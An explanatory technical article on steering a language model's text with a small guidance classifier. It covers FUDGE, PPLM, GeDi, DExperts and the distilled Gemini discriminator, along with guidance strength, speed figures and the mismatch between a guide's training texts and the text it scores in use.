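# Distilling a fast guidance classifier from a language model, and the gap between its training and its use

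## How can a small classifier steer a language model?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Guided decoding adjusts those probabilities while the model runs. A second, much smaller model, called the guide, scores the possible next pieces for a property wanted in the finished text, such as positive sentiment or the absence of insults, and pieces with good scores become more likely. The weights of the large model, called the generator, do not change. In papers, the guide is also called a discriminator, a guidance classifier, a prefix scorer or a value model, and the wanted property is called the attribute, written a.

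A guide has to use little compute because it runs at every step. One way to build such a guide is knowledge distillation, which trains a small or fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower one. The guide is usually trained on text that people wrote, but it is used to score text that the generator has just produced, partly under the guide's own influence. It is harder than the published success rates suggest to tell whether that difference does real damage, and whether distillation or some other training method repairs it.

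An alternative is to retrain the generator, but Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* against relying on retraining alone. It takes a lot of computation, and small later changes to the weights can undo the result. More fundamentally, they argue, acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the setting, and developers can't list all of those before training. They recommend correcting a model's behaviour as it runs. A guide is one fairly simple way to do that.

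### Tokens, hidden states and teacher forcing

The language model, or generator, writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items. The text so far is the prefix, and any token that could come next is a candidate token. To process a prefix, the generator turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position. The top layer's hidden state at the latest position is a kind of summary of the whole prefix, and a final step converts it into one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to give probabilities. The software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and starts again.

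Training works differently, because a training text already exists in full. The model can predict every token from the true tokens before it, all in one parallel pass. This is teacher forcing, which is still the implicit standard for large language models, as Fahes, Schmid and Arnab note in *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026). For a fixed text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the model minimises

loss = − Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

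and every yᵢ₋₁ in that formula comes from the text, even where the model would have written something else. When the model later generates, its own earlier outputs take the place of the true tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The "teacher" in the phrase is just the fixed text, and has nothing to do with the teacher model in distillation. A guide that learns from prefixes cut out of fixed texts is learning by teacher forcing in the same sense.

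### The Bayes factorisation

The generator supplies p(x | prefix), the probability of a candidate x. Steering requires p(x | prefix, a), the probability of x given that the finished text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | prefix, a) = p(a | prefix + x) · p(x | prefix) / p(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

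p(x | prefix, a) ∝ p(a | prefix + x) · p(x | prefix)

The generator already computes the right-hand factor, and the guide estimates the other. If the guide's probabilities were exact, the procedure would sample exactly from p(X | a), the distribution of complete texts X that have attribute a. Multiplying the steps together over a complete text leaves p(X) · p(a | X) / p(a), which equals p(X | a), because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Letting the generator write freely and discarding every text without the attribute would give the same distribution, but would waste a lot of computation.

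It is easy to misread what p(a | prefix + x) means. It is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, whatever the prefix looks like now. "The food was awful, but" is negative as it stands, and could still open a warm review. Written out, the exact value is an average over every continuation c that the generator might produce:

p(a | prefix + x) = Σ p(c | prefix + x) · p(a | prefix + x + c)

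Nobody can compute that sum for real text, so a guide has to approximate it.

### FUDGE

*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced a simple way to train the approximation. The method starts with complete texts, labeled 1 if they have the attribute and 0 if they don't. Every prefix of a text, from the first token alone to the whole text, becomes a training example with that text's label. A positive review of 100 tokens becomes 100 training examples, all labeled "positive", including one that contains only the word "The".

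It is correct to label every prefix with the label of its finished text, even though a prefix such as "The" opens many positive and many negative reviews. A classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss learns to predict the fraction of a prefix's occurrences that led to a positive review. This fraction is the probability that the Bayes factorisation requires, at least for texts like those in the training set, which for two of the three tasks in *FUDGE* were samples from the generator itself.

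The classifier is typically a small recurrent network, with three layers of 300 units each, that steers GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters. At each step it rescores only the language model's 200 most probable tokens, because scoring the whole vocabulary would take too much computation. On a topic-control task, Yang and Klein got a success score of 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so stopping at 200 seems to lose little control. The limit probably also protects fluency, because it excludes every token the language model ranks below the top 200, however highly the classifier would have scored it.

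The clearest sign of forecasting comes from poetry. Given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet, the system had to write a second line in iambic metre that rhymes with the first and ends a sentence at the tenth syllable. Unguided GPT-2 Medium failed on all 154 prompts. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one example, the second line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come two syllables too early. The guided model produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Scoring only the present state of the line would give no basis for favouring "pretty".

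For topic control, Yang and Klein also tried a decoder that added a fixed bonus to topic words at the next position. It scored 0.14, below the unguided model's 0.22, and often repeated the topic words. This is weaker evidence for foresight than it appears, because the bonus decoder had no trained classifier.

### Other sources of guidance

FUDGE is one of several designs. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes another, PPLM, which attaches a tiny classifier to the generator's hidden states. At each step, PPLM computes the gradient that would raise the classifier's score and shifts the generator's stored states in that direction. It is slow because it typically repeats this update three to ten times before producing the next-token probabilities.

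*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small class-conditional language model, which is trained to write text that matches a label. It runs this model twice on the same prefix, once with the wanted label and once with its opposite, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two next-token distributions into an attribute score for every candidate next token at once. With the same generator, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.1 seconds.

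*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) replaces the attribute score with two small language models, one fine-tuned on wanted text (the expert) and the other on unwanted text (the anti-expert). It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, scales the difference by a constant, and adds the result to the generator's logits. This weights each candidate's probability by the ratio of its expert to its anti-expert probability, raised to the power of that constant.

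### Guidance strength

That power is the guidance strength, and nearly every method has some version of it. For a guide of the FUDGE type the rule becomes

p(x | prefix, a) ∝ p(x | prefix) · p(a | prefix + x)^λ

Setting λ = 0 leaves the generator unguided, λ = 1 gives the Bayes factorisation, and larger values increase the guide's influence. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which distils the guide for its Gemini method, sets λ to 5.

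Suppose the prefix is "The waiter was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and there are only three candidates.

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Guide's score | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.755 | 0.963 |
| rude | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.00002 |
| young | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.037 |

At strength 1, the products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.53, gives the fourth column. At strength 5, the guide's scores first shrink to about 0.328, 0.00001 and 0.031. The chance of "rude" falls from nearly one in three before guidance to about one in 57,000.

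This is fine if the guide is right. Now suppose that the training reviews happened to praise a lot of young waiters, and the guide gives "young" 0.9 where the correct figure is 0.5. At strength 1 the probability of "young" rises from 0.189 to 0.295, which hardly matters. At strength 5 it rises from 0.037 to 0.42. The odds between two candidates u and v, with guide scores s(u) and s(v), show why:

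odds of u against v = [p(u | prefix) / p(v | prefix)] · [s(u) / s(v)]^λ

An error that multiplies one score by r multiplies the odds by r^λ. Here r is 1.8 and λ is 5, so the error multiplies the odds by about 19.

Even rare errors of this kind can do harm. Over a text of 50 tokens, a guide that scores 200 candidates per step computes 10,000 scores. Strong guidance shifts probability towards the candidates with the highest scores, where overestimates are concentrated.

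Yang and Klein noted that FUDGE users could scale the guide's output in this way, but chose not to do so themselves because it "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Their objection is fair, since at λ = 5 the result is no longer the generator's distribution given the attribute. Most others have accepted this in exchange for stronger control. Krause and colleagues raise GeDi's score to the power 30, but this doesn't make its guidance six times as strong as Gemini's in any useful sense, because GeDi divides its log-probabilities by the length of the text before computing the score.

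GeDi also shows how a flaw in the guide can distort the output when guidance is strong. One version, steering away from toxic text, sometimes produced very short samples that broke off mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suspected that the guide could not give a confident "non-toxic" score until a text had ended, so ending early was the safest way to score well. They fixed this manually by building in an assumption that the text was not toxic. Dathathri and colleagues found a similar weakness in PPLM, where unchecked steering soon led to unrealistic text that did little more than score well with the classifier. They added two terms to keep the output close to that of the original generator.

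### How researchers score control and fluency

To measure control, researchers usually run a separate classifier over the finished texts and report how many have the attribute. This classifier needs to be trained on different examples from the guide, even if the two have different architectures. Otherwise both may learn the same accidental cues, which would make the guide look better than it is. Krause and colleagues split their training data in half for this reason when they tested their class-conditional models. Automatic classifiers also overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the DExperts paper. Many papers therefore add human ratings.

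The standard automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a reference language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually counts as greater fluency. For diversity, papers report Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, which are the numbers of distinct single tokens, pairs and triples, each divided by the length of the text.

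Increasing control reduces fluency for two reasons, which the scores do not separate. First, text with the desired attribute may be rarer, in which case even a perfect guide would push the generator towards less probable tokens. In the couplet test, for example, Shakespeare's own second lines had a perplexity of 334. Second, the guide makes errors, which lead to odd word choices when guidance is strong.

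Varying the strength of the guidance shows the trade-off between control and fluency. FUDGE's topic version has a setting for how many topic words the text should contain, which multiplies the guide's log-scores. When Yang and Klein raised it from 2 to 8, success rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5. Liu and colleagues found a similar smooth curve for sentiment in DExperts, and chose a strength of 3.2 because above it the same loss of fluency produced a smaller gain in sentiment control. At moderate strength, the loss of fluency can be hard to see. Human raters found 78% of FUDGE's outputs on topic, against 16% for unguided GPT-2, and rated the guided text slightly higher for fluency, at 4.30 against 4.11 out of 5.

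Perplexity can be a misleading measure of the quality of steered text. When Yang and Klein increased the bonus in their topic-word decoder from 4 to 32, perplexity improved from 34.7 to 7.5, but Dist-1 fell from 0.33 to 0.01. The text had become a loop of topic words, which is very easy for a language model to predict. Perplexity depends on the reference model too. In the main topic test, this decoder's output had a perplexity of 34 under one model and 7,802 under another. Perplexity can also stay flat while the writing gets worse. In the PPLM sentiment experiments, steering barely changed perplexity (42.1 before, 41.8 after) but lowered human fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79.

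Neither attribute likelihood nor perplexity means much alone, so Liu and colleagues combine them for Gemini in an "excellent rate", the share of samples with an attribute likelihood above 90% and a perplexity below 40. This is sensible, but it doesn't measure diversity, so a repetitive text with the desired attribute can pass.

### Distillation and soft targets

A FUDGE guide learns from labels that are 0 or 1. Distillation lets it learn from probabilities instead. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. A large "teacher" network first processes each training example, and a smaller "student" then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, called soft targets. These contain information that a label leaves out. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*,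 Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph labelled "cat", for which a teacher might output 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, so the student also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox.

When a guide's attribute is yes-or-no, the soft target is a single number. A positive review is labeled 1 at every prefix, but a teacher might output 0.55 after "The food" and 0.2 after "The food was awful", and the student can learn directly from that change.

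The standard loss adds two terms, one for the true label and one for the gap between teacher and student:

loss = cross-entropy(student, label) + w · KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and w sets the teacher's weight. People usually divide both models' logits by a number called the temperature before comparing them, which flattens the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperatures, with the logits centred on zero, matching the probabilities amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits.

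Fang and colleagues review theoretical work suggesting that a teacher's quality in this scheme depends on how close its probabilities come to the true ones, so the most accurate teacher is not necessarily the best. This matters for guides because they steer the language model with probabilities and don't need to give a yes-or-no verdict on each prefix.

The gains from distillation can be large. On handwritten digits, a small network that Hinton and colleagues trained without distillation made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets of a larger network, which itself made 67. When they removed every 3 from the distillation examples, the small network still recognized most of the 3s in the test. It missed 133 of 1,010, mainly because its learned bias for the 3 class was much too low, and raising that bias reduced the misses to 14. When they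 distilled on only 7s and 8s, the network got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction. A distilled classifier can therefore learn a fair amount about kinds of input that were absent from distillation, but its probabilities for them may be badly off, which matters for guidance because those probabilities steer the language model.

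## How is a slow classifier distilled into a fast one?

Distilling a guide is worthwhile only if the teacher is too slow to run while the generator produces text. A guide's speed depends mainly on its inputs. A generator's hidden states are useful inputs because the generator learned to produce them from far more text than any labelled dataset contains. But to score a candidate token this way, the classifier needs the hidden state that comes *after* that token, which requires running the generator on it.

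### One pass per candidate

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a classifier that uses the generator's features after each candidate token needs 50,257 passes of the generator at every position. Generating 50 tokens this way takes about 2.5 million passes, compared with 50 for unguided generation.

Each of these passes is at least short, covering only one token. In a transformer, the computation for a new token depends on earlier text only through vectors called keys and values, which are stored for every layer and position. Dathathri and colleagues describe how software caches these vectors so that the generator doesn't have to reprocess the prefix for each candidate. According to Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), a cache reduces the work of scoring k candidates at each of m steps from the order of km² tokens to the order of km. Running the candidates in parallel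 shortens the wait further, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic and takes extra memory for each candidate.

The 2.5 million figure is a worst case, because most of the vocabulary is implausible at any given step. A common decoding rule called nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports that this set usually holds between one and a thousand tokens. The rule depends only on the generator's probabilities, so a decoder could apply it first and send only the remaining tokens to the slow classifier. With FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates, a text of 50 tokens would take 10,000 passes, which is far fewer than 2.5 million but still 200 times as many as unguided generation needs.

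Scoring candidates one at a time can add little compute if the scoring model is small. Deng and Raffel's method, RAD, runs a separate GPT-2 Small on each candidate. By their estimate, this multiplies the compute for decoding by 3.4 when the generator is GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 when it is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. A guide that reads the generator's own features can't benefit in this way, because each candidate requires a pass of the generator, which takes more compute the larger the generator is.

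Guides that need a separate call for every candidate token are still slow with newer models. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, compared such guides with their own, which scores the whole vocabulary in one call. On a summarisation dataset, generation took an average of 19.4 seconds with the per-candidate guides and 2.99 seconds with theirs. One-call scoring restricts what a guide can express, and *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) analyses this limit in terms of matrix rank.

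### The slow discriminator

Gemini, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a slow classifier in training and a fast copy of it in generation. The two classifiers, which the paper calls the "normal" and "faster" discriminators, are trained together while the generator, GPT-2 Large, stays fixed.

The slow discriminator runs quickly in training because the text already exists, and one pass of GPT-2 under teacher forcing computes the hidden states at all positions. It is slow only during generation, when it has to evaluate 50,257 possible next tokens at each position instead of one known token.

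The slow discriminator is a two-layer network. It reads hᵢ, GPT-2's top-layer hidden state after token i:

gᵢ = ReLU(W_g hᵢ + b_g)

slow logit = W₀ gᵢ

p_slow(a | x₁ … xᵢ) = σ(slow logit)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. W_g is a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, and W₀ is a single row. Hidden states in GPT-2 Large have 1,280 entries, so this network has about 1.6 million weights, roughly 0.2% of the generator's 774 million.

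The teacher in Gemini is a small head on the features of a large model, GPT-2. The head learns what "positive" means from labelled movie reviews and what "sports" means from labelled news articles, so its output is not GPT-2's own judgement of the attribute. If the head picks up a misleading cue from the reviews, the student will learn it too, even if GPT-2's features would have supported a better judgement.

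The top layer may also be a poor source for some attributes. PPLM's classifiers use it too, and PPLM completed no couplets correctly in the couplet test. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor, and suspected that this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer. FUDGE's classifiers, which take the text itself as input, did much better. Sentiment and topic are probably easier to extract from the top layer than rhyme.

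To train the slow discriminator, Liu and colleagues first average its probabilities over all T positions of a text, then compare the average with the text's label y, which is 1 or 0:

p_avg = (1/T) Σ p_slow(a | x₁ … xᵢ)

L_xe = − y ln p_avg − (1 − y) ln(1 − p_avg)

The published formula has a stray minus sign before the average, which would leave the logarithm undefined. The paper uses the average because it made training smoother in its experiments.

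This choice has a side effect that they don't discuss. FUDGE applies cross-entropy to every prefix separately, which is why the correct forecast for a prefix gives the lowest loss. With an average, this no longer holds. Imagine texts of two tokens, in which the first token is always the same and the second settles whether the text is positive. If 60% of the texts are positive, the right probability after the first token is 0.6. Suppose the classifier outputs s there, and correctly outputs 1 or 0 after the second token. The average is then (1 + s)/2 for a positive text and s/2 for a negative one, and the expected loss is

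− 0.6 ln((1 + s)/2) − 0.4 ln(1 − s/2)

which is lowest at s = 0.8. If 80% of the texts are positive, it is lowest at s = 1. In longer texts of this kind the exaggeration is stronger.

It is hard to say how much this affects a trained Gemini. The movie reviews are half positive and half negative, which removes the distortion for a completely neutral opening. A small network also can't fit each prefix independently. But the teacher's outputs may be poor estimates of p(a | prefix), even before the student tries to copy them.

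### The fast discriminator

The fast discriminator has to score a candidate w without running GPT-2 on it. It reads hᵢ₋₁, the hidden state before the candidate, and e_w, the fixed vector that represents w at GPT-2's input (its embedding). It combines them in a gated network:

g = W_g hᵢ₋₁ + b_g

r = σ(W_r e_w + U_r g + b_r)

z = σ(W_z e_w + U_z g + b_z)

n = tanh(W_n e_w + b_n + r · (U_n g + c_n))

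o = ReLU((1 − z) · n + z · g)

fast logit = W₀ o

The dots mean entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula is nearly one step of a gated recurrent unit, a standard component for processing sequences. The vector g summarises the prefix, and n is a proposed replacement for g that takes the candidate into account. The gate r controls how much of g enters n, and the gate z controls how much of each of g's 1,280 entries to keep.

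W_g, b_g and W₀ are the same weights as in the slow discriminator. Liu and colleagues share them to save parameters, but sharing also leaves the remaining weights less to learn. If z were 1 in every entry, o would equal ReLU(W_g hᵢ₋₁ + b_g), and the fast logit would be exactly the slow logit of the prefix without the candidate. The remaining weights therefore only have to learn how a candidate changes that score. After "The food was", for example, "awful" should lower the score a lot and "served" should barely change it.

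Scoring the entire vocabulary with these equations also takes little compute, because each matrix multiplies either a vector that depends only on the prefix or one that depends only on the candidate. Software can compute the prefix products once per position and the candidate products once for all texts. Scoring each candidate then takes some simple arithmetic on vectors of 1,280 numbers, instead of a pass through GPT-2 Large's 36 layers.

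### Training the two together

For each training text, the distillation loss compares the two logits at every position from the second onwards, since the fast discriminator needs a hidden state before the token that it scores:

L_kd = 1/(T − 1) · Σ (slow logitᵢ − fast logitᵢ)²

The fast logit at position i depends on hᵢ₋₁ and the actual next token in the text. The total loss is L_xe + L_kd.

Liu and colleagues match logits instead of probabilities because the sigmoid is almost flat at its extremes. Suppose the teacher's logit is −6 and the student's is +6, so that their probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.9975. The squared difference between the probabilities has a slope of only about 0.005 with respect to the student's logit, so training would hardly correct this large error, whereas the squared difference between the logits has a slope of 24.

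This choice has some independent support. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that squared error on logits gave better students than the usual Kullback–Leibler loss. But when Hinton and colleagues shrank their digit-recognition student to 30 units per layer, it learned best at moderate temperatures of 2.5 to 4, rather than at the high temperatures where distillation amounts to matching logits. They concluded that a student much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge may do better if training ignores the teacher's very negative logits. Their networks had ten classes, so it is unclear how far this applies to a single yes-or-no logit.

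The effect of a logit error on steering also depends heavily on the logit's value, but the loss treats all errors of the same size alike. At guidance strength 5, raising a candidate's logit from 5 to 6 multiplies its weight by about 1.02, while raising it from −6 to −5 multiplies the weight by about 145. Errors at low logits matter when all the candidates have low scores, for example when the attribute is positive sentiment and the text has opened with several complaints.

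Gemini's teacher and student discriminators learn at the same time and share weights, whereas in the usual form of distillation the teacher is finished before the student starts. The distillation loss therefore changes the teacher too, pushing it towards judgements that the student can reproduce. This may well be helpful, since subtle judgements that the student can't copy are no use during generation. No term in the training loss compares the student's own output with the label, so the labels affect the student only through the teacher's logits and the shared weights. Training ran for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) at seven or eight minutes each on an Nvidia A100 machine, or about a day for each task.

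### Approximating the teacher

Liu and colleagues write that if w is the token that follows in a training text, the fast discriminator's probability "will be identical to" the slow discriminator's. This is true of the quantity both are meant to estimate, since the prefix plus its next token is the same text either way, but not of the two networks' outputs. If their outputs were identical, L_kd would always be zero and distillation would be unnecessary.

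GPT-2 computes hᵢ from the new token and the keys and values from every earlier position in every layer, while the fast discriminator gets all its information about earlier text from the single vector hᵢ₋₁. Suppose a review begins "I expected to hate this film" and, a hundred words later, continues "but I was wrong". When GPT-2 processes "wrong", its attention layers can directly use the stored vectors for "hate". The fast discriminator can use "hate" only if hᵢ₋₁ still encodes it in a form that a small network can extract.

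In principle, hᵢ₋₁ carries the information a powerful enough student needs to match the teacher exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all the conditions for the proof. So hᵢ₋₁ identifies the whole prefix, and together with the candidate it determines hᵢ.

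This doesn't help a small student much. Two different hidden states can still be extremely hard to tell apart in the way its task requires. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last hidden state to future work. To reproduce the teacher exactly, the fast discriminator would in effect have to work out the prefix from one vector and redo GPT-2's computation on the new token in a single gated step.

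Earlier text may be especially hard to recover from the top layer. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover information from the hidden states of a 12-layer transformer. A probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, equivalent to choosing among about 9 and 54 equally likely tokens. Over the same layers, the hidden state became a better predictor of the next token. This suggests that the last layer replaces some easily readable context with information for the prediction. The evidence for Gemini is indirect, because Kim's transformer is much smaller than GPT-2 Large and the probe recovered a word rather than the sentiment it conveyed.

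Error also arises because the distillation loss compares the fast discriminator with its teacher on only one candidate token per position, the one that the reviewer or journalist wrote. During generation, the discriminator also scores the other 50,256 tokens, and those scores depend on how well it generalises from similar tokens after similar prefixes.

### Choosing the next token

During generation, GPT-2 runs once per position and produces both the latest hidden state and the unguided next-token probabilities. The fast discriminator uses that hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary, and the decoder combines these scores with GPT-2's probabilities at guidance strength 5.

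Two filters then narrow the choice of next token, in a procedure that Liu and colleagues call attribute-driven nucleus sampling. The first is ordinary nucleus sampling on GPT-2's unguided probabilities, with a threshold of 0.9. It protects fluency by removing tokens that are very unlikely under GPT-2, whatever their attribute score. The second filter ranks the remaining tokens by the guide's score alone and keeps just enough of the highest-ranked ones for their steered probabilities to add up to 0.3. The decoder draws the next token from this final set.

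The second filter is adapted from GeDi. Krause and colleagues' version also keeps any token that scores above a fixed level, because they see no need to discard a token that is acceptably certain to suit the attribute. Gemini has no such exception, so its filter can be very strict.

The earlier example of "The waiter was" shows how strict the second filter is. All three candidates ("friendly", "rude" and "young") pass the first filter, because GPT-2's two most probable words have a combined probability of only 0.8, which is below the threshold. In the second filter, "friendly" has the highest guide score, and its steered probability of 0.963 is enough to reach the 0.3 threshold alone. The filter therefore removes the other two, and the decoder writes "friendly" every time.

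Suppose again that the guide overestimates "young" at 0.9. Without the second filter, "friendly" would still be more likely, at 0.58 against 0.42. But "young" now has the highest guide score, and its probability of 0.42 is enough to satisfy the filter, so the filter removes "friendly". The decoder then writes "young" every time, which worsens an error that strong guidance had already magnified.

A real vocabulary usually has more candidates near the top, so the result will seldom be this extreme, but the filter still tends to favour overestimated tokens. It also narrows the range of words, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter is why Gemini's diversity is low.

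### How fast is the result?

Liu and colleagues timed each method on an Nvidia A100 machine, generating 1,000 samples in batches of 50.

| Method | Seconds per token | Relative to unguided GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unguided | 0.030 ± 0.002 | 1.0 |
| FUDGE (their own implementation) | 0.030 ± 0.009 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 0.077 ± 0.006 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.193 ± 0.090 | 6.4 |
| PPLM | 1.028 ± 0.130 | 34 |

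Gemini was about 13 times as fast as PPLM, a gap large enough that there is little doubt it is real. In this test, PPLM updated GPT-2's stored states five times for every token.

Gemini's speed advantage over GeDi is less certain. GeDi's time varied a lot, and its overhead here is much larger than in Krause and colleagues' test, where guidance made the larger GPT-2 XL take only about 1.6 times as long. Deng and Raffel estimate that GeDi multiplies the computation GPT-2 Large needs for decoding by 1.9, which would make GeDi faster than Gemini. They calculated the amount of computation rather than measuring time, and they put PPLM at only 4 times the unguided amount, so their figures probably understate real delays. Still, the ranking of GeDi and Gemini could easily depend on hardware, batch size and code quality.

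The table has no entry for the slow discriminator, so it doesn't show how much time distillation saved. A fair test would give the slow discriminator only the tokens that pass the first filter. The same shortcut would speed up Gemini, which scores all 50,257 candidates and then discards most of them.

More surprisingly, FUDGE's small recurrent guide, which was not distilled, added no measurable time, while Gemini's distilled guide made generation take 2.6 times as long. Distillation makes a guide that uses the generator's features fast enough to be practical, but a guide without those features is faster still. The reason to choose Gemini over FUDGE must therefore be better control, which Liu and colleagues report.

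## How do the training texts differ from what the classifier meets in use?

Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's better control to a smaller mismatch between training and use. They point out that earlier guides learn from a labelled corpus but then have to score text written by GPT-2. The term "mismatch" covers five differences, and a fix for one may not help with another.

| What differs | In training | In use |
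|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | A person reviewing a film | GPT-2, continuing "The potato" |
| How much of the text exists | A whole review | "The food was awful, but" |
| Which next tokens get a score | "awful", which the reviewer wrote after "The food was" | Every token that could follow "The food was" |
| Whether the guide influenced the text | An ordinary GPT-2 sample | "The painting is a masterpiece, and a true work of art" |
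| What the score does | Predicts a label | Multiplies a token's probability |

Liu and colleagues trained on film reviews and then tested sentiment control on prompts that included "The potato". The sentence about the painting is from Gemini's output. Few guides have all five problems. FUDGE, for example, trains on prefixes, and for two of its tasks the training texts came from the generator.

The more serious differences would leave the guide's scores wrong even with unlimited training data and capacity. They break the Bayes factorisation, because the guide is trained to estimate the wrong number. The other differences only make the right number harder to estimate.

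### Label shift

The factorisation requires the probability that a text will have the attribute when the generator completes a given prefix. A review corpus instead gives the probability when people completed it. Label shift is the difference between these two probabilities for the same prefix.

Suppose that 50% of the reviews in the corpus beginning "The film starts slowly, but" end up positive, because reviewers who complain about the opening often have other complaints. GPT-2 nearly always follows "but" with praise, so 80% of the reviews it generates from those words end up positive. A guide trained on the corpus learns to predict 0.5, and training it on more reviews only brings its prediction closer to 0.5.

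This difference also affects steering one token earlier, after "The film starts slowly,". Suppose GPT-2 gives "but" a probability of 0.4 and "and" 0.6, and "and" leads to a positive text 40% of the time in both settings. The correct products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "but" and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "and", so "but" should have a probability of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24) = 0.57. The corpus-trained guide scores "but" at 0.5 instead of 0.8, which changes the products to 0.20 and 0.24 and lowers the probability of "but" to 0.45. At guidance strength 5, the correct scores would give "but" a probability of 0.96, and the guide's scores give it 0.67.

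Label shift doesn't always harm the steering. If the corpus figures for two candidates were 0.5 and 0.25 and the generator's were 0.8 and 0.4, the steering would still be exactly right even though every score was wrong, because a factor common to all candidates cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

Some label shift comes from the way people assemble datasets. The film-review corpus is half positive and half negative by design, but GPT-2's texts need not split evenly. If this were the only difference, the odds of a positive ending would be off by the same factor for every prefix, and a developer could correct them by adding a constant to the guide's logit. A shift from 50% to 80% positive multiplies the odds by 4, so the constant would be ln 4, or about 1.39. But GPT-2 and human reviewers also continue particular prefixes differently, which no single constant can correct.

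### Prefix shift

In prefix shift, the guide has to score different prefixes in use than in training, but the right score for any given prefix stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where the contexts that the model visits change even though the best continuation of a given context may not.

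Prefix shift would cause no errors if the training data were unlimited and included every kind of prefix at least occasionally. A real guide has limited data and a small network, so it fits the prefixes that are common in training at the expense of the rest. For example, a guide that has learned from film reviews that "unpredictable" is usually praise will probably misjudge "The car's brakes are unpredictable", which is clearly a criticism.

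Guidance causes prefix shift of its own, because it makes some prefixes more common than they are in the generator's ordinary text. For an exact guide at strength 1, Bayes' rule limits the effect:

p(prefix | a) / p(prefix) = p(a | prefix) / p(a) ≤ 1 / p(a)

If half of the generator's texts would have the attribute without guidance, guidance can't make any prefix more than twice as common, so ordinary samples would be good training material. If only 1% would have it, some prefixes could become 100 times as common. Stronger guidance removes this limit. In the "The waiter was" example, strength 5 raised the probability of "friendly" from 0.5 to 0.963, a factor of 1.93. Ten such steps would make the resulting prefix about 700 times as common as in ordinary GPT-2 text.

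For these guided prefixes, the factorisation still requires the chance that the *unguided* generator would finish the text with the attribute. If trainers instead labelled each prefix by the outcome of the guided text, they would reduce prefix shift but create label shift. Nearly every prefix would count as a success, and the guide would learn that almost any token is safe.

### Unfinished texts and unseen tokens

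Training only on finished reviews gives a classifier no correct value to learn for an unfinished one, such as "The food was awful, but". Adding more finished reviews doesn't help, because none of them ends there. This breaks the factorisation, but cutting the training texts into prefixes, as Yang and Klein do for FUDGE, removes the difference between training and use.

A prefix of more than a few words rarely occurs twice in a corpus, so the classifier normally sees only one next token for it in training, whereas in use it must score a whole vocabulary of candidates. This gap is an estimation problem, since with unlimited text every possible next token would eventually appear.

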